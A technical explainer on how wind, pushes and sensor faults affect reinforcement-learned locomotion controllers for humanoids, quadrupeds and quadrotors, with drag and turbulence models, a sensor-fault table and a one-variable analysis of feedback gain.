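# Wind, Sensor Errors and Learned Robot Locomotion: How Reinforcement-Learned Controllers Magnify Disturbances and How to Make Them Robust

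## How a learned locomotion controller senses, acts and is disturbed

A locomotion controller turns a command, such as a walking speed and direction, into motor efforts that keep a robot upright and moving as commanded. Engineers long wrote these controllers by hand from models of the robot's mechanics, but many now train a neural network by reinforcement learning. A program lets the network act, scores the result with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network to collect more reward. The trained network, called the robot's policy, turns sensor readings and commands into actions. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes policies trained entirely in simulation as a widely used way to build walking controllers.

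Outdoors, a robot running such a policy encounters conditions that the simulator represented crudely or left out. Wind and collisions push the robot, and sensors give false readings. These pushes and sensor errors interact because the policy computes its actions from sensor readings and those actions change the next readings, a cycle called a closed loop.

### One control step

The Booster T1 humanoid robot is a convenient example because *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents its controller from training to deployment. Encoders in the motors report the angles and speeds of twelve leg joints. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines gyroscopes and accelerometers, reports how fast the trunk is turning. The policy also needs the direction of gravity relative to the trunk. No single sensing element measures that, so software estimates it from turning rates and accelerations.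 The policy's other inputs are its own previous action, the velocity command, and a two-number clock signal that sets the stepping rhythm, which bring the full observation to 47 numbers.

From these the policy computes twelve numbers, each an offset from a joint's default angle. Default plus offset gives the target angle, q_des. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller on each motor then converts the target into a torque τ:

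τ = k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle and q̇ its speed. The constant k_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and k_d like a damper that resists fast movement. The torques move the legs, the feet push against the ground, the body moves, and the sensors measure the new state.

The T1's policy runs 50 times a second and its PD controllers run faster, which is typical. Frey and colleagues give 50 to 200 updates a second for locomotion policies and roughly 200 to 1,000 for motor control. On the T1, Wang and colleagues measured a lag of 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a joint command and seeing the joint begin to move, about half of one 20-millisecond policy step.

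Designers disagree about how much a policy should rely on state estimation. The walking controller in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020), built for the four-legged ANYmal robot, took body velocity and orientation from a state estimator. Menlo's *Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, the design notes for a robot called Asimov, leaves linear velocity out of the policy's 45-number observation because the real robot cannot measure it and a policy trained to depend on it would transfer badly. A velocity estimate helps the policy detect a shove early, but the estimate can also be wrong.

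A quadrotor, an aircraft lifted by four rotors, goes through the same cycle. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs about 30 grams. An onboard filter estimates position, velocity and orientation from the IMU, an optical-flow camera and a range sensor. Each observation has 22 numbers: position error, orientation written as a matrix, linear and angular velocity, and the previous action. The policy receives the last 32 observations and outputs a total thrust and three desired turning rates. A fast conventional controller on the aircraft, called the inner loop, converts these into motor commands. Since a quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, an error in its estimated orientation soon causes a sideways acceleration.

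### Training in simulation

Reward design decides what the policy learns to care for in practice, and the T1's reward is typical in being a weighted sum of many terms. It pays for matching the commanded velocity and for staying up. It subtracts for tilting, for torque, and for changing the action from one step to the next. Training maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards,

J = E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ],

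where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The penalty on changing actions already contains a conflict that runs through all work on robustness. A policy that changes its actions little passes less sensor noise to the motors, but it also answers a gust less sharply.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects new experience with the current policy and makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old experience, uses it to learn the long-term value of each action, and steers the policy toward valuable actions, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a SAC-based method to train a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in minutes,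 where PPO needed hours, and the policy walked stably on the real robot. Given this earlier result, Frey and colleagues seem out of date in writing in July 2026 that methods which reuse old data had not yet proven effective for legged locomotion.

Most teams then copy the policy to the hardware without further training. To make this work, they vary the simulator's physics during training, which is called domain randomization. For the T1, Wang and colleagues randomized masses, friction, joint stiffness and terrain, added noise to the observations, delayed signals by up to 20 milliseconds, and applied kicks and pushes. They also trained a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and is needed only during training. The critic received clean signals and the exact force of each push. The policy received neither, so it had to learn to cope with pushes from their effects on the body,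 as it would outdoors.

### Blind and perceptive controllers

A blind controller uses only proprioception, the sensing of the robot's own body. Lee and colleagues argued for this approach in 2020 because joint encoders and IMUs are the most durable and reliable sensors a legged robot has. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot reliably measure friction or softness, and vegetation, snow and water obstruct them. Their policy was trained only on rigid simulated ground, but it walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, without a failure.

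Because the robot is blind, it will walk off a cliff if commanded to, as the same paper acknowledges. Even on safer ground it has to feel its way, so its gait is conservative.

A perceptive controller adds exteroception, the sensing of the robot's surroundings. Some controllers first build a height map of the terrain and give the policy samples from it. Others feed depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance, straight into the network. *ViSiR-Parkour* (Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a quadruped that jumps and climbs, giving the network two depth images of 48 by 64 pixels and 42 numbers about the robot's own body. The images provide over six thousand depth readings per observation, which let the robot place its feet on stepping stones that a blind robot would have to find by touch. They also add many more inputs that weather can corrupt.

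### Two routes to failure

Three equations describe the loop for any of these robots:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), d(t))

o(t) = h(s(t)) + n(t)

a(t) = policy(o(t))

The state s(t) is the true physical situation at step t: positions, speeds, orientation, the ground underfoot. The action a(t) is what the policy puts out, and d(t) is the disturbance, a physical influence that the controller did not choose. The function f stands for the physics together with the inner loop, and it gives the next state. The function h gives what perfect sensors and estimators would report in that state. The corruption n(t) is the difference between that ideal report and the actual one, so it covers noise, but also bias, delay and dropout. The sum is the observation o(t). (Policies with memory, like the Crazyflie's, use past observations as well, and the velocity command enters o(t) from outside. Neither changes the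 argument.)

A disturbance changes the robot's physical state, s(t+1). If the sensors work, the next observation matches that state, so the policy responds to something that happened. The robot may still fall because the push was too strong or the response was too slow or badly chosen.

Corrupted observations disturb the robot only through the policy, which computes a different action from them and so moves the body differently. With the settings of ViSiR-Parkour, if an observation error shifts one action by 0.1, that joint's target moves by 0.025 radians, and the spring term of the motor controller adds about 3 newton-metres of torque that would be absent with a correct observation. Whether the control loop then damps or magnifies the error depends on the policy and the robot together.

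Researchers in reinforcement learning make the same distinction. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for robust learning, separates an "observation-disruptor", which alters the observations the policy receives, from an "environment-disruptor", which changes the environment itself and includes wind. It also has a disruptor for actions, which represents motors that do not execute commands exactly. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) likewise defines observation changes as those that leave the system's true state unchanged.

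In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained controllers with four algorithms to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then injected the same waveforms into the observations, the actions or the physics. A false reading that lasted two control steps did little harm even when it was very large, but a tap of the same length on the pole often made the controllers lose control of it. When a sawtooth-shaped error kept repeating in the observations, all four kinds of controller struggled to balance the pole and their scores quickly dropped to zero. The results don't show which injection point is worst, because the disturbances are measured in different units at each one. They do suggest that the duration of a sensor error matters a great deal, since a persistent error keeps producing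 wrong actions.

### Wind takes both routes

Wind is the obvious example of a disturbance. It pushes on the robot's body with a force that grows roughly with the square of the relative wind speed, making the robot drift, lean or turn. This force belongs to d(t), but wind also has effects outside d(t).

Wind also affects the inertial measurement unit (IMU). *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a thesis on small aircraft, models acceleration as the only IMU signal that depends on the wind. Even when the accelerometer measures a gust's effect correctly, the reading can cause an error, because the software that estimates the vertical relies partly on it. If a gust accelerates the body sideways at 1 metre per second squared, an estimate based on the accelerometer alone is about 6 degrees off. Gyroscope readings reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

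Buffeting also shakes the sensor, though there is less evidence for this effect. *Wind Gust Detection using Physical Sensors in Quadcopters* (2019) found that a standard classifier could use a small drone's inertial readings to recognize the speed of wind from a consumer fan. This shows that wind affects the readings, but the experiments did not separate vibration from real motion or involve a learned controller.

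Wind can also affect perceptive robots through whatever it carries or moves. Falling snow creates false lidar returns, hides what lies behind it and weakens the signal, according to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), which covers lidar for road vehicles. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports from trials for off-road vehicles that airborne dust near the sensor can produce the strongest echo and dominate the measured points. Snow on the ground is a problem even in still air, because it is bright and has little texture. In one test in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), the stereo cameras could not infer depth from it at all, which left the robot's terrain map empty.

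Grass provides the clearest case of a false image causing a bad action. In a trial in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a tracked robot approached a log hidden in tall grass. Its lidar did not penetrate the grass, so the map showed the top of the grass and no log. A controller that relied on the map treated the gap above the log as a drop, lowered the robot's front flippers to descend, and wedged them under the log. A controller that ignored the map drove over the log. The paper does not mention wind, but wind would make the problem worse because the false surface would move between scans.

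The problems in the last two paragraphs don't affect a blind robot, but it is still vulnerable to IMU errors. In a snowstorm, a perceptive robot can be pushed, estimate the vertical incorrectly and receive false terrain data within the same second.

Few robots carry sensors that measure wind directly. Al Tasim and Sun (2026) explain in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* that airflow sensors add weight, cost and calibration work that small aircraft can rarely accommodate. Saj and colleagues note that very small drones also lack sensors for aerodynamic force. In the notation above, d(t) does not appear in o(t). The policy can detect a gust only from the motion that follows, or from a mismatch between the thrust it commanded and the acceleration that resulted, and by then the robot has already moved.

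### Pushed beyond the training data

A strong push can do harm even if it is brief and every sensor works. It can leave the robot in a posture or at a speed that was rare in training, and training has done little to shape the policy's output in such states.

Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, trained two simulated quadruped controllers with random pushes, each a sudden change in body velocity of up to 1 metre per second along each horizontal axis. They then tested both on 2,000 pushes of up to 3 metres per second. Both controllers coped well within the trained range, but falls became common beyond it and their results diverged, with the newer design surviving over 300 more of the pushes than the standard one.

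Falling is one such unfamiliar state, because training programs usually end an episode the moment the robot's body touches the ground, so the policy is never trained on what comes next. A real robot's motors are still running then, and Wang and colleagues warn that the policy's actions become unpredictable. In ViSiR-Parkour they let each simulated fall run on for 0.1 seconds, or five control steps, so that the policy could learn safer movements on the way down. They chose this length by trial, as longer windows made the robot too cautious to attempt hard terrain.

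### Judging performance

The simplest measure is how often the robot stays up, given as the share of pushes it survives or obstacles it crosses. Tracking error measures how closely the robot follows its commands. For walking robots, it is usually the difference between commanded and actual velocity or heading. For aircraft, it is usually the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of position, which is the square root of the average squared deviation from the path and so gives large deviations more weight.

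Training maximizes return, the total reward over an episode, and benchmark papers often report it. Return depends on the chosen reward terms and their weights, so returns from different papers are not comparable. Lee and colleagues also measured energy use, through a mechanical cost of transport, which is the positive power the joints deliver divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. On moss, it was 0.423 for their learned controller and 0.625 for the older hand-designed one.

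In that comparison, the older controller kept falling, and an operator set it back on its feet each time. The averages covered only the stretches when it was walking, so the energy figures understate the difference, as the paper points out.

The choice of measuring instrument also matters. Xiao and colleagues took a real quadruped's body velocity from the robot's own IMU. This is workable for comparing two controllers in calm conditions, but it would be a mistake in a study of sensor corruption, because the fault being tested would also corrupt the score.

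## Specifying the wind and the sensor faults to prepare for

To train or test a controller for bad conditions, engineers must first quantify the disturbance d(t) and the sensor corruption n(t). "Strong wind" is too vague, because a steady 12 m/s wind tilts a 2.6 kg quadrotor by a few degrees but pushes a 50-gram one with a force of about twice its weight. Likewise, an orientation error of half a degree can be harmless or serious, depending on how long it lasts.

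### From wind speed to force

Air moving past a robot exerts a drag force

F = ½ ρ (C_d A) v²

where ρ is the density of air, about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level, and v is the speed of the air relative to the robot. A is the frontal area and C_d a number that depends on shape. Only their product matters for the force, so engineers often work with that product, the drag area, directly.

The quadrotor that Al Tasim and Sun simulated at the University of Oklahoma has a mass of 2.59 kg and a horizontal drag area of 0.038 m². A 4 m/s wind pushes it with 0.37 N, and a 12 m/s wind with 3.35 N. To stay in place, the aircraft tilts until the sideways part of its thrust cancels the drag:

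tan θ = F / (m g) = 3.35 / 25.4, so θ ≈ 7.5°

Their conventional baseline controller is allowed to tilt the aircraft up to 35 degrees, enough to hold it against a steady wind of nearly 28 m/s. A steady 12 m/s wind is therefore well within its limit, and variation in the wind is harder to handle.

Wind load also depends on the robot's own speed. The humanoid Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race in 45.66 seconds, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). It averaged 8.8 m/s, so even in still air it would meet a relative wind as fast as a fresh breeze. With an assumed drag area of 0.3 m², the drag at that speed is about 14 N in still air and 35 N in a 5 m/s headwind.

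Wind speed usually increases with height. Al Tasim and Sun use a power law,

U(z) = U_ref (z / 10 m)^α

in which U_ref is the mean speed at 10 metres and α depends on the terrain and the weather. With α = 1/7, a common assumption for open country, 12 m/s at 10 metres becomes 16.7 m/s at 100 metres, and the force on the quadrotor nearly doubles to 6.5 N. The simulated wind also changes direction with height, by 3 to 8 degrees per 100 metres.

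Forecasts normally give the wind speed at 10 metres, and the same law gives lower speeds closer to the ground, where a walking robot operates. At a height of 1 metre, the speed is about 72% of the speed at 10 metres, and the force is about half. Al Tasim and Sun did not need this range and hold the speed constant below 10 metres, so using their formula for a legged robot would overstate the load.

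### Turbulence and gusts

Wind speed fluctuates around its mean. Turbulence intensity measures the size of these fluctuations as the standard deviation of the speed divided by the mean. Al Tasim and Sun set it between 0.08 and 0.25 for each flight. At a mean of 12 m/s and an intensity of 0.25, a gust two standard deviations above the mean reaches 18 m/s and pushes their quadrotor with 7.5 N, more than twice the force at the mean speed.

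Intensity says nothing about pace, and for that a designer needs a spectrum, which shows how the variance divides among slow and fast fluctuations. The Oklahoma simulation uses the von Kármán spectrum, a standard model in aeronautics. For fluctuations along the wind, its usual form is

S(f) = 4σ² (L/U) / [1 + 70.8 (f L/U)²]^(5/6)

Here f is frequency, σ the standard deviation of the wind speed, U the mean speed, and L a length comparable to the size of the largest eddies. The curve is nearly flat at low frequencies and falls as f^(−5/3) at high ones. If L is 100 metres and U is 12 m/s, the bend between these two ranges is near 0.014 Hz, so a large share of the variation comes from slow rises and falls in speed that last tens of seconds.

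A simulator's grid spacing also limits how short the eddies in its turbulence can be. Al Tasim and Sun computed a frozen block of turbulence 1,200 metres on a side, with grid points about 19 metres apart (64 along each edge), and flew the aircraft through it. This grid cannot represent eddies shorter than about 38 metres, which take three seconds to sweep past at 12 m/s, while the simulated motors respond with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. The simulated wind therefore tests slow compensation well but quick reactions only mildly.

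To cover the whole range of conditions, they used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws from every slice. The parameters include mean speed, direction, intensity, α and the change of direction with height. They also capped the mean wind at 20 m/s, which affects their hardest tests. A label of 15 m/s refers to the wind at 10 metres, and with α = 1/7 the wind at 100 metres would exceed 20 m/s, so the cap lowers it.

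### The jet from a fan

Indoor experiments use fans, whose wind is narrow and local. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, trained a 50-gram quadrotor to fly through gates while fans blew across its path. In their simulator, the mean speed at a distance x downstream of the fan and r from the jet's axis is

u(r, x) = u₀ · x₀/(x₀ + x) · exp(−r² / 2w(x)²), with w(x) = w₀ + 0.18x

The middle factor makes the speed at the centre fall with distance, and w(x) makes the jet spread. With the paper's values of x₀ = 0.20 m and w₀ = 0.10 m, a jet that starts at 10 m/s slows to 2.9 m/s half a metre away, and its width w grows from 10 to 19 centimetres. The model sets the wind to zero more than three widths from the axis. A drone that flies across the jet at 1 m/s, half a metre from its start, passes through the core in about 0.4 seconds, so the load rises and falls much faster than in the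 Oklahoma turbulence.

Habel and colleagues then add turbulence from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random fluctuation with a constant pull back toward its mean:

dX = θ (μ − X) dt + s dW

The term s dW is a small random kick, μ is the mean, and 1/θ is the correlation time, roughly how long a fluctuation persists. They varied the correlation time between 0.08 and 0.40 seconds. The process takes a line or two of code, and its spectrum falls as f^(−2) at high frequencies, close to the von Kármán curve. Occasional bursts of short, random duration serve as gusts.

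The drag law, with a drag area of 0.012 m², converts the result into a force. At 3.5 m/s, the strongest wind in Habel and colleagues' real flights, the force is 0.09 N, or 18% of the drone's weight. To counter it, the drone must tilt about 10 degrees, more than the Oklahoma quadrotor needs at 12 m/s. Habel and colleagues switched the wind on in half of the training episodes and drew the starting speed u₀ between 1 and 10 m/s. They chose the ranges to cover, and slightly exceed, what they had measured from the real fans. This is a sensible rule for any specification because it ties the ranges to the conditions the robot will meet and leaves a margin.

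### Wind on a walking robot

Consider a humanoid of 35 kg with a drag area of 0.3 m², in a wind of 15 m/s at body height, with the force acting 0.7 metres above the ground. All four values are assumptions. The drag law gives about 41 N, or 12% of the robot's weight, and a tipping moment of 29 N·m about the ground. To balance that moment, the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's support effectively acts, has to move downwind by

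Δ = F h / (m g) = 29 / 343 ≈ 0.084 m

The centre of pressure cannot leave the area under and between the feet. If the feet extend 10 centimetres from the ankle in that direction, a shift of 8 centimetres leaves only 2 centimetres for all other corrections. The robot can also lean into the wind. If its centre of mass is also 0.7 metres up, a lean of about 7 degrees has the same effect as that shift. A gust to 21 m/s then doubles the force to 81 N, and the robot probably has to take a step.

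The drag area is the least certain of these assumptions. The most detailed check on it comes from wind-tunnel tests of iRonCub, a 43 kg, child-sized humanoid from the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, designed to fly with jet engines on its back and forearms. In *Learning Aerodynamics for the Control of Flying Humanoid Robots*, Paolino, Nava and colleagues (2025) mounted the robot on a pole and took 400 measurements in 19 postures. Their plots show a drag area of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 m² when the robot is upright. The assumed 0.3 m² is therefore at the top of the range for a small humanoid, and using 0.2 m² would lower the load from 41 to 28 N.

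The drag area varied by less than 5% with airspeed, except at some side-on angles where the support pole disturbed the measurement. This supports the square law. Posture changed the drag area by almost 20%. In the team's flow simulations, about 95% of the drag came from the pressure difference between the front and back of the body, and the rest from friction along its surface.

Simple shapes are a poor substitute for such measurements. Hui, Paolino and colleagues (2022), in *Centroidal Aerodynamic Modeling and Control of Flying Multibody Robots*, computed the flow around a model of iRonCub made of plain cylinders. Their fitted formula implies a drag area of 0.40 m² head-on and 0.23 m² side-on. The head-on value is at least a third higher than the later measurements, although differences in posture may explain part of the gap.

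Even the wind-tunnel measurements cover only a steady load, because the tunnel's turbulence intensity was below 0.1% and Paolino and colleagues averaged each force over ten seconds. They also ran balancing tests on the standing robot, but without real wind. They fed invented wind data to the controller, and the robot shifted its weight in response.

### Short pushes in place of wind

Most work on legged robots uses short random pushes in place of wind. Wang and colleagues kicked and pushed the simulated T1, and Xiao and colleagues abruptly changed their quadruped's velocity. Work on hand-designed controllers does much the same. For example, *Whole-Body Control Framework for Humanoid Robots with Heavy Limbs* (2025) applies 40 N to the base of a simulated humanoid, which is almost exactly the wind load worked out above, but only for one second.

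Hardware tests are even cruder. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual methods as pushing by hand, kicking, dragging with ropes, poking with sticks and swinging balls. It proposes a pneumatic ram instead, tested on the humanoid Digit as it walked in place. The ram makes pushes repeatable, but each push is still a brief impact.

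Training with pushes doesn't reproduce the steady load of wind. The largest push along one axis in Xiao and colleagues' training, 1 m/s, would instantly give the 35 kg humanoid 35 N·s of momentum. A 41 N wind force delivers the same momentum in 0.85 seconds and continues to act. The robot should return to upright after a push but keep leaning in a steady wind. A reward that penalizes tilting, as the T1's does, discourages this lean.

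Independent pushes also lack wind's correlation in time. The wind at one moment is a good predictor of the wind a second later, and a policy with memory could use that, but only if the training wind behaves the same way. A simulated velocity jump also stays the same size when the robot crouches or tucks in its arms, so the policy can't learn that exposing less area to the wind helps.

Training with pushes may still help a robot handle gusts, because both require quick recovery. We can't say how much it helps, since hardware tests of legged robots walking in measured wind are very hard to find. Robots that work outdoors have certainly encountered wind, but those runs can't confirm a specification without a record of the wind speed.

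*Biped Robots Control in Gusty Environments with Adaptive Exploration Based DDPG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), one of the few studies of a walking robot in wind, simulated a biped with legs 20 centimetres long and a torso 8 centimetres tall. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process generated the wind at four levels, from Beaufort 3 (4.3 m/s) to Beaufort 6 (12.2 m/s), with average forces from 0.13 to 0.71 N. The team built three variants of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. The first had a reshaped reward, the second treated the steps before a fall as partial successes and tried more random actions when the wind was strong, and the third combined all these changes.

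The team trained each version once at each wind level, for 5,000 episodes, and measured how far the robot walked in ten seconds. At level 5, the robot with standard DDPG fell immediately, while the modified versions kept walking, though more slowly. At level 6, every version fell immediately. The robots had learned to leap forward and dive, which gains a little distance before the fall.

These results come from favorable conditions. The simulated robot had a sensor for wind force, which real robots rarely have. Zhang and colleagues calculated the force from the torso's size alone, so the legs and posture did not affect it. Their listed forces also fit the drag law poorly. Wind speed rises 2.8-fold from level 3 to level 6, which should multiply the force by about eight, but the listed force rises only 5.3-fold. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between versions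 may be due to chance. The study does show that wind with a realistic time pattern is easy to add to a walking simulator.

### Kinds of sensor fault

Many faults of a single sensor fit one equation,

y(t) = (1 + k) x(t − δ) + b(t) + w(t)

where x is the true value and y the reading. The constant k is a scale error, δ a delay, b a bias that may drift, and w white noise, which is independent from one reading to the next. Dropouts, stuck values and false depth need separate rules.

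Fan, Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing*, built a sensor fault model from measurements. They fitted infrared distance sensors into the feet of an ANYmal quadruped and recorded readings at various distances and angles. The sensors were accurate within about 0.6 metres when they faced the surface squarely. Noise and missing readings increased with distance and at slanting angles. In training, the team simulated a fixed offset, an error proportional to distance, random noise, missing readings and delay.

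| Fault | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | The true value plus a fresh random error each time | 0.6° in roll and pitch (Al Tasim and Sun) |
| Bias | The true value plus a constant | A fixed offset in the joint angles (Fan and colleagues) |
| Drift | The true value plus a slowly wandering error | GPS, gyroscope and accelerometer (Al Tasim and Sun) |
| Scale error | The true value times a wrong factor | A gyroscope that reads 2% high |
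| Delay | An old value | 20 to 60 milliseconds (Fan and colleagues) |
| Dropout | Nothing, or a placeholder | Missing distances set to zero (Fan and colleagues) |
| Stuck value | The last reading, repeated | A frozen sensor driver |
| False depth | The distance to the wrong surface | The top of tall grass above a log |

The error from a delay is roughly the delay times the rate at which the measured quantity changes. If the trunk turns at 100 degrees per second, a 20-millisecond delay makes the measured angle wrong by about 2 degrees. The error is largest when the robot moves fastest, which is often just after a gust. If dropouts are filled with zeros, a missing reading from a distance sensor in a foot looks the same as contact with the ground, so the policy has to learn to tell a dropout from a landing.

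One sensor's fault can also corrupt another sensor's data. Fan and colleagues compared their foot sensors with a perfect terrain map, which the robot read at the calculated position of each foot. A constant error in the joint angles shifted those positions, so the robot read terrain heights from the wrong places. Performance fell much faster with the map than with the foot sensors.

The Oklahoma sensor model is a good starting point for realistic noise levels. It has noise of 0.6 degrees in roll and pitch, 1.5 degrees in heading, 0.3 degrees per second in turning rate and 0.05 m/s² in acceleration. GPS noise is 0.7 metres in position and 0.15 m/s in velocity, and barometric height noise is 0.8 metres. Update rates range from 10 times a second for GPS to 200 for the gyroscope and accelerometer.

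Such errors are easier to judge when converted into an equivalent wind speed. If the quadrotor's roll estimate is off by a constant 0.6 degrees, a controller that aims for level flight holds the aircraft at a 0.6-degree tilt. Its thrust then pushes it sideways with 25.4 × tan 0.6° ≈ 0.27 N, as much as a 3.4 m/s wind would.

Ready-made benchmarks cover only part of the list. *Observation Disruptor*, a documentation page for Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium test suite, gives options for Gaussian noise, uniform noise (any value between two limits, all equally likely) and a constant shift, applied at every step or at regular intervals. Another option sends the observation and the reward to a language model prompted to act as an adversary and alter the numbers. The page mentions time delays as a cause of sensing errors, but its sample code has no setting for delay, drift, dropout or stuck values.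 The code also adds the same random number to every entry of the observation, so a joint angle and a velocity receive the same numerical error despite their different units. Real sensors don't fail that way, so anyone who uses the suite for a robot should set the noise separately for each sensor.

### Why the duration of an error matters

Persistent errors are harder to filter out than errors that change at every reading. Suppose a filter averages the last N readings, each with an error of standard deviation σ. If ρ_k is the correlation between errors k readings apart, the variance of the average is

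σ_avg² = (σ²/N) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N) ρ_k], summed over k = 1 to N − 1

For white noise, every ρ_k is zero and the error shrinks to σ/√N, so averaging 25 readings cuts an error of 0.6 degrees to 0.12. For a constant bias, every ρ_k is one, the bracket equals N, and averaging does not reduce the error. Errors that persist for a fraction of a second fall in between. At 50 readings a second, averaging 25 readings cuts a 0.6-degree error with a correlation time of 0.2 seconds to 0.43 degrees.

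Even where averaging reduces noise, it adds delay. Twenty-five readings at this rate span about half a second, so their average lags the present by 0.24 seconds. A delay that long is a serious problem for a robot in gusty wind.

The difference between noise and bias grows when software adds up readings over time, as it does to get an angle from a gyroscope. White noise of 0.3 degrees per second, sampled 200 times a second, adds up to an error of about 0.07 degrees in ten seconds, while a constant bias of the same size adds up to 3 degrees unless another sensor corrects it. A specification that gives only a gyroscope error of 0.3 degrees per second could mean either.

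Sensor errors can be correlated with the wind as well as with their own past values. When the wind on the Oklahoma quadrotor jumps from 12 to 18 m/s, the extra 4.2 N accelerates the aircraft sideways at 1.6 m/s² until it tilts further. Until then, this acceleration throws off the accelerometer's estimate of vertical by about 9 degrees before gyroscope correction, fifteen times the simulated noise. Any error left after correction coincides with the gust. A simulator that draws wind and orientation error independently will rarely produce that combination, so it is better to simulate the accelerometer and the estimation software and let the gust cause the error.

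## Why feedback through a learned policy magnifies sensor errors

How far a sensor error moves a robot depends largely on the policy's gain, or how much the action changes for a given change in the observation. A high-gain policy reacts strongly to gusts and false readings alike, because both appear as the same change in its input.

### A robot with one variable

One state is enough to show the problem. Let x be how far a robot leans from upright:

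x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + u(t) + d

u(t) = −k [x(t) + n(t)]

Here u is the controller's correction, k is its gain and n is the sensor error. The constant d is the lean that a steady wind adds per step. Without control, any lean grows by 5% per step. Real robots can be harder to balance. If a humanoid is modelled as an inverted pendulum with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up, its lean grows by about 8% in every 20-millisecond step.

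Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t+1) = (1.05 − k) x(t) − k n(t) + d

The lean settles only if 1.05 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k has to be between 0.05 and 2.05.

Suppose first that the sensor has white noise of standard deviation σ and there is no wind. Once the motion has settled, the variance V of the lean is the same at every step, so V = (1.05 − k)² V + k²σ². The typical lean is therefore

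√V = kσ / √[1 − (1.05 − k)²]

Under a constant bias b or a constant wind d, the lean settles at a fixed value, which we find by setting x(t+1) equal to x(t). This value is −kb/(k − 0.05) for the bias and d/(k − 0.05) for the wind.

| Gain k | Lean from white noise | Lean from bias (size) | Lean from steady wind | Change in action per step from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32σ | 2.0b | 20d | 0.15σ |
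| 1.0 | 1.0σ | 1.05b | 1.05d | 2.4σ |
| 1.9 | 3.6σ | 1.03b | 0.54d | 14σ |

At a gain of 0.1, noise has little effect, but the wind produces a lean of 20d because the correction barely outpaces the toppling, so any constant error has a long time to build up. At 1.9, the wind error is small, but the noise error is eleven times what it was at 0.1. The robot now overcorrects. Since 1.05 − 1.9 is −0.85, each reaction carries the lean past upright to the other side, and the sway from one false reading is still fading when the next ones arrive. Noise in the motor commands grows even more than noise in the lean, increasing more than ninetyfold between the lowest and highest gain.

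High gain therefore resists steady wind but lets noise through, while very low gain fails against both wind and bias. The bias error is larger than b at every gain, because k/(k − 0.05) is always greater than one. The controller drives the reading toward zero, and a sensor with bias b reads zero when the robot leans by b in the opposite direction.

If gusts give an independent random push of typical size s at every step, the typical lean is 3.2s at k = 0.1, 1.0s at k = 1.0 and 1.9s at k = 1.9. The highest of these gains works best against steady wind, but its overcorrection makes it worse than the middle one against gusts.

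The best gain depends on how large the wind is relative to the noise. The k that minimizes the sum of the squared noise error and the squared steady-wind error is about 1.05 when d equals σ, about 0.35 when the wind is a tenth as large as the noise, and about 1.8 when it is ten times as large.

Delay narrows the range of k that keeps the robot stable. If each reading is one step old, k must be below 1, compared with 2.05 without delay. At k = 0.9, this delay raises the noise error from 0.91σ to 2.5σ. The Booster T1's designers simulated delays of up to one full policy step.

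Memory can remove the trade-off for steady wind, though not for the start of a gust. A controller with k = 0.2 can also keep a running sum of its readings and subtract 0.01 times that sum from each action. A steady wind then eventually causes no lean, and the noise error is only 0.43σ. But the sum takes time to build up, so when the wind starts, the lean climbs to 4.7d over the first eleven steps before it falls. Memory doesn't help with bias either, since the robot still ends up leaning by b.

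### The same trade-off in every feedback controller

None of this depends on learning. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, a set of MIT course notes, express the conflict in one equation for linear systems. At each frequency f, let S(f) be the share of a disturbance that remains in the motion despite the controller, and T(f) the share of sensor noise that the controller turns into motion. Then

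S(f) + T(f) = 1

Both are complex numbers, so they can be large at the same time, but they can't both be close to zero.

Disturbances are mostly slow and measurement noise is mostly fast, so engineers can limit this problem by using strong feedback at low frequencies and weak feedback at high ones, as the notes recommend. This works against white noise but not against bias and drift, which are as slow as the wind. The robot needs a second source of information to distinguish bias and drift from a real change in lean.

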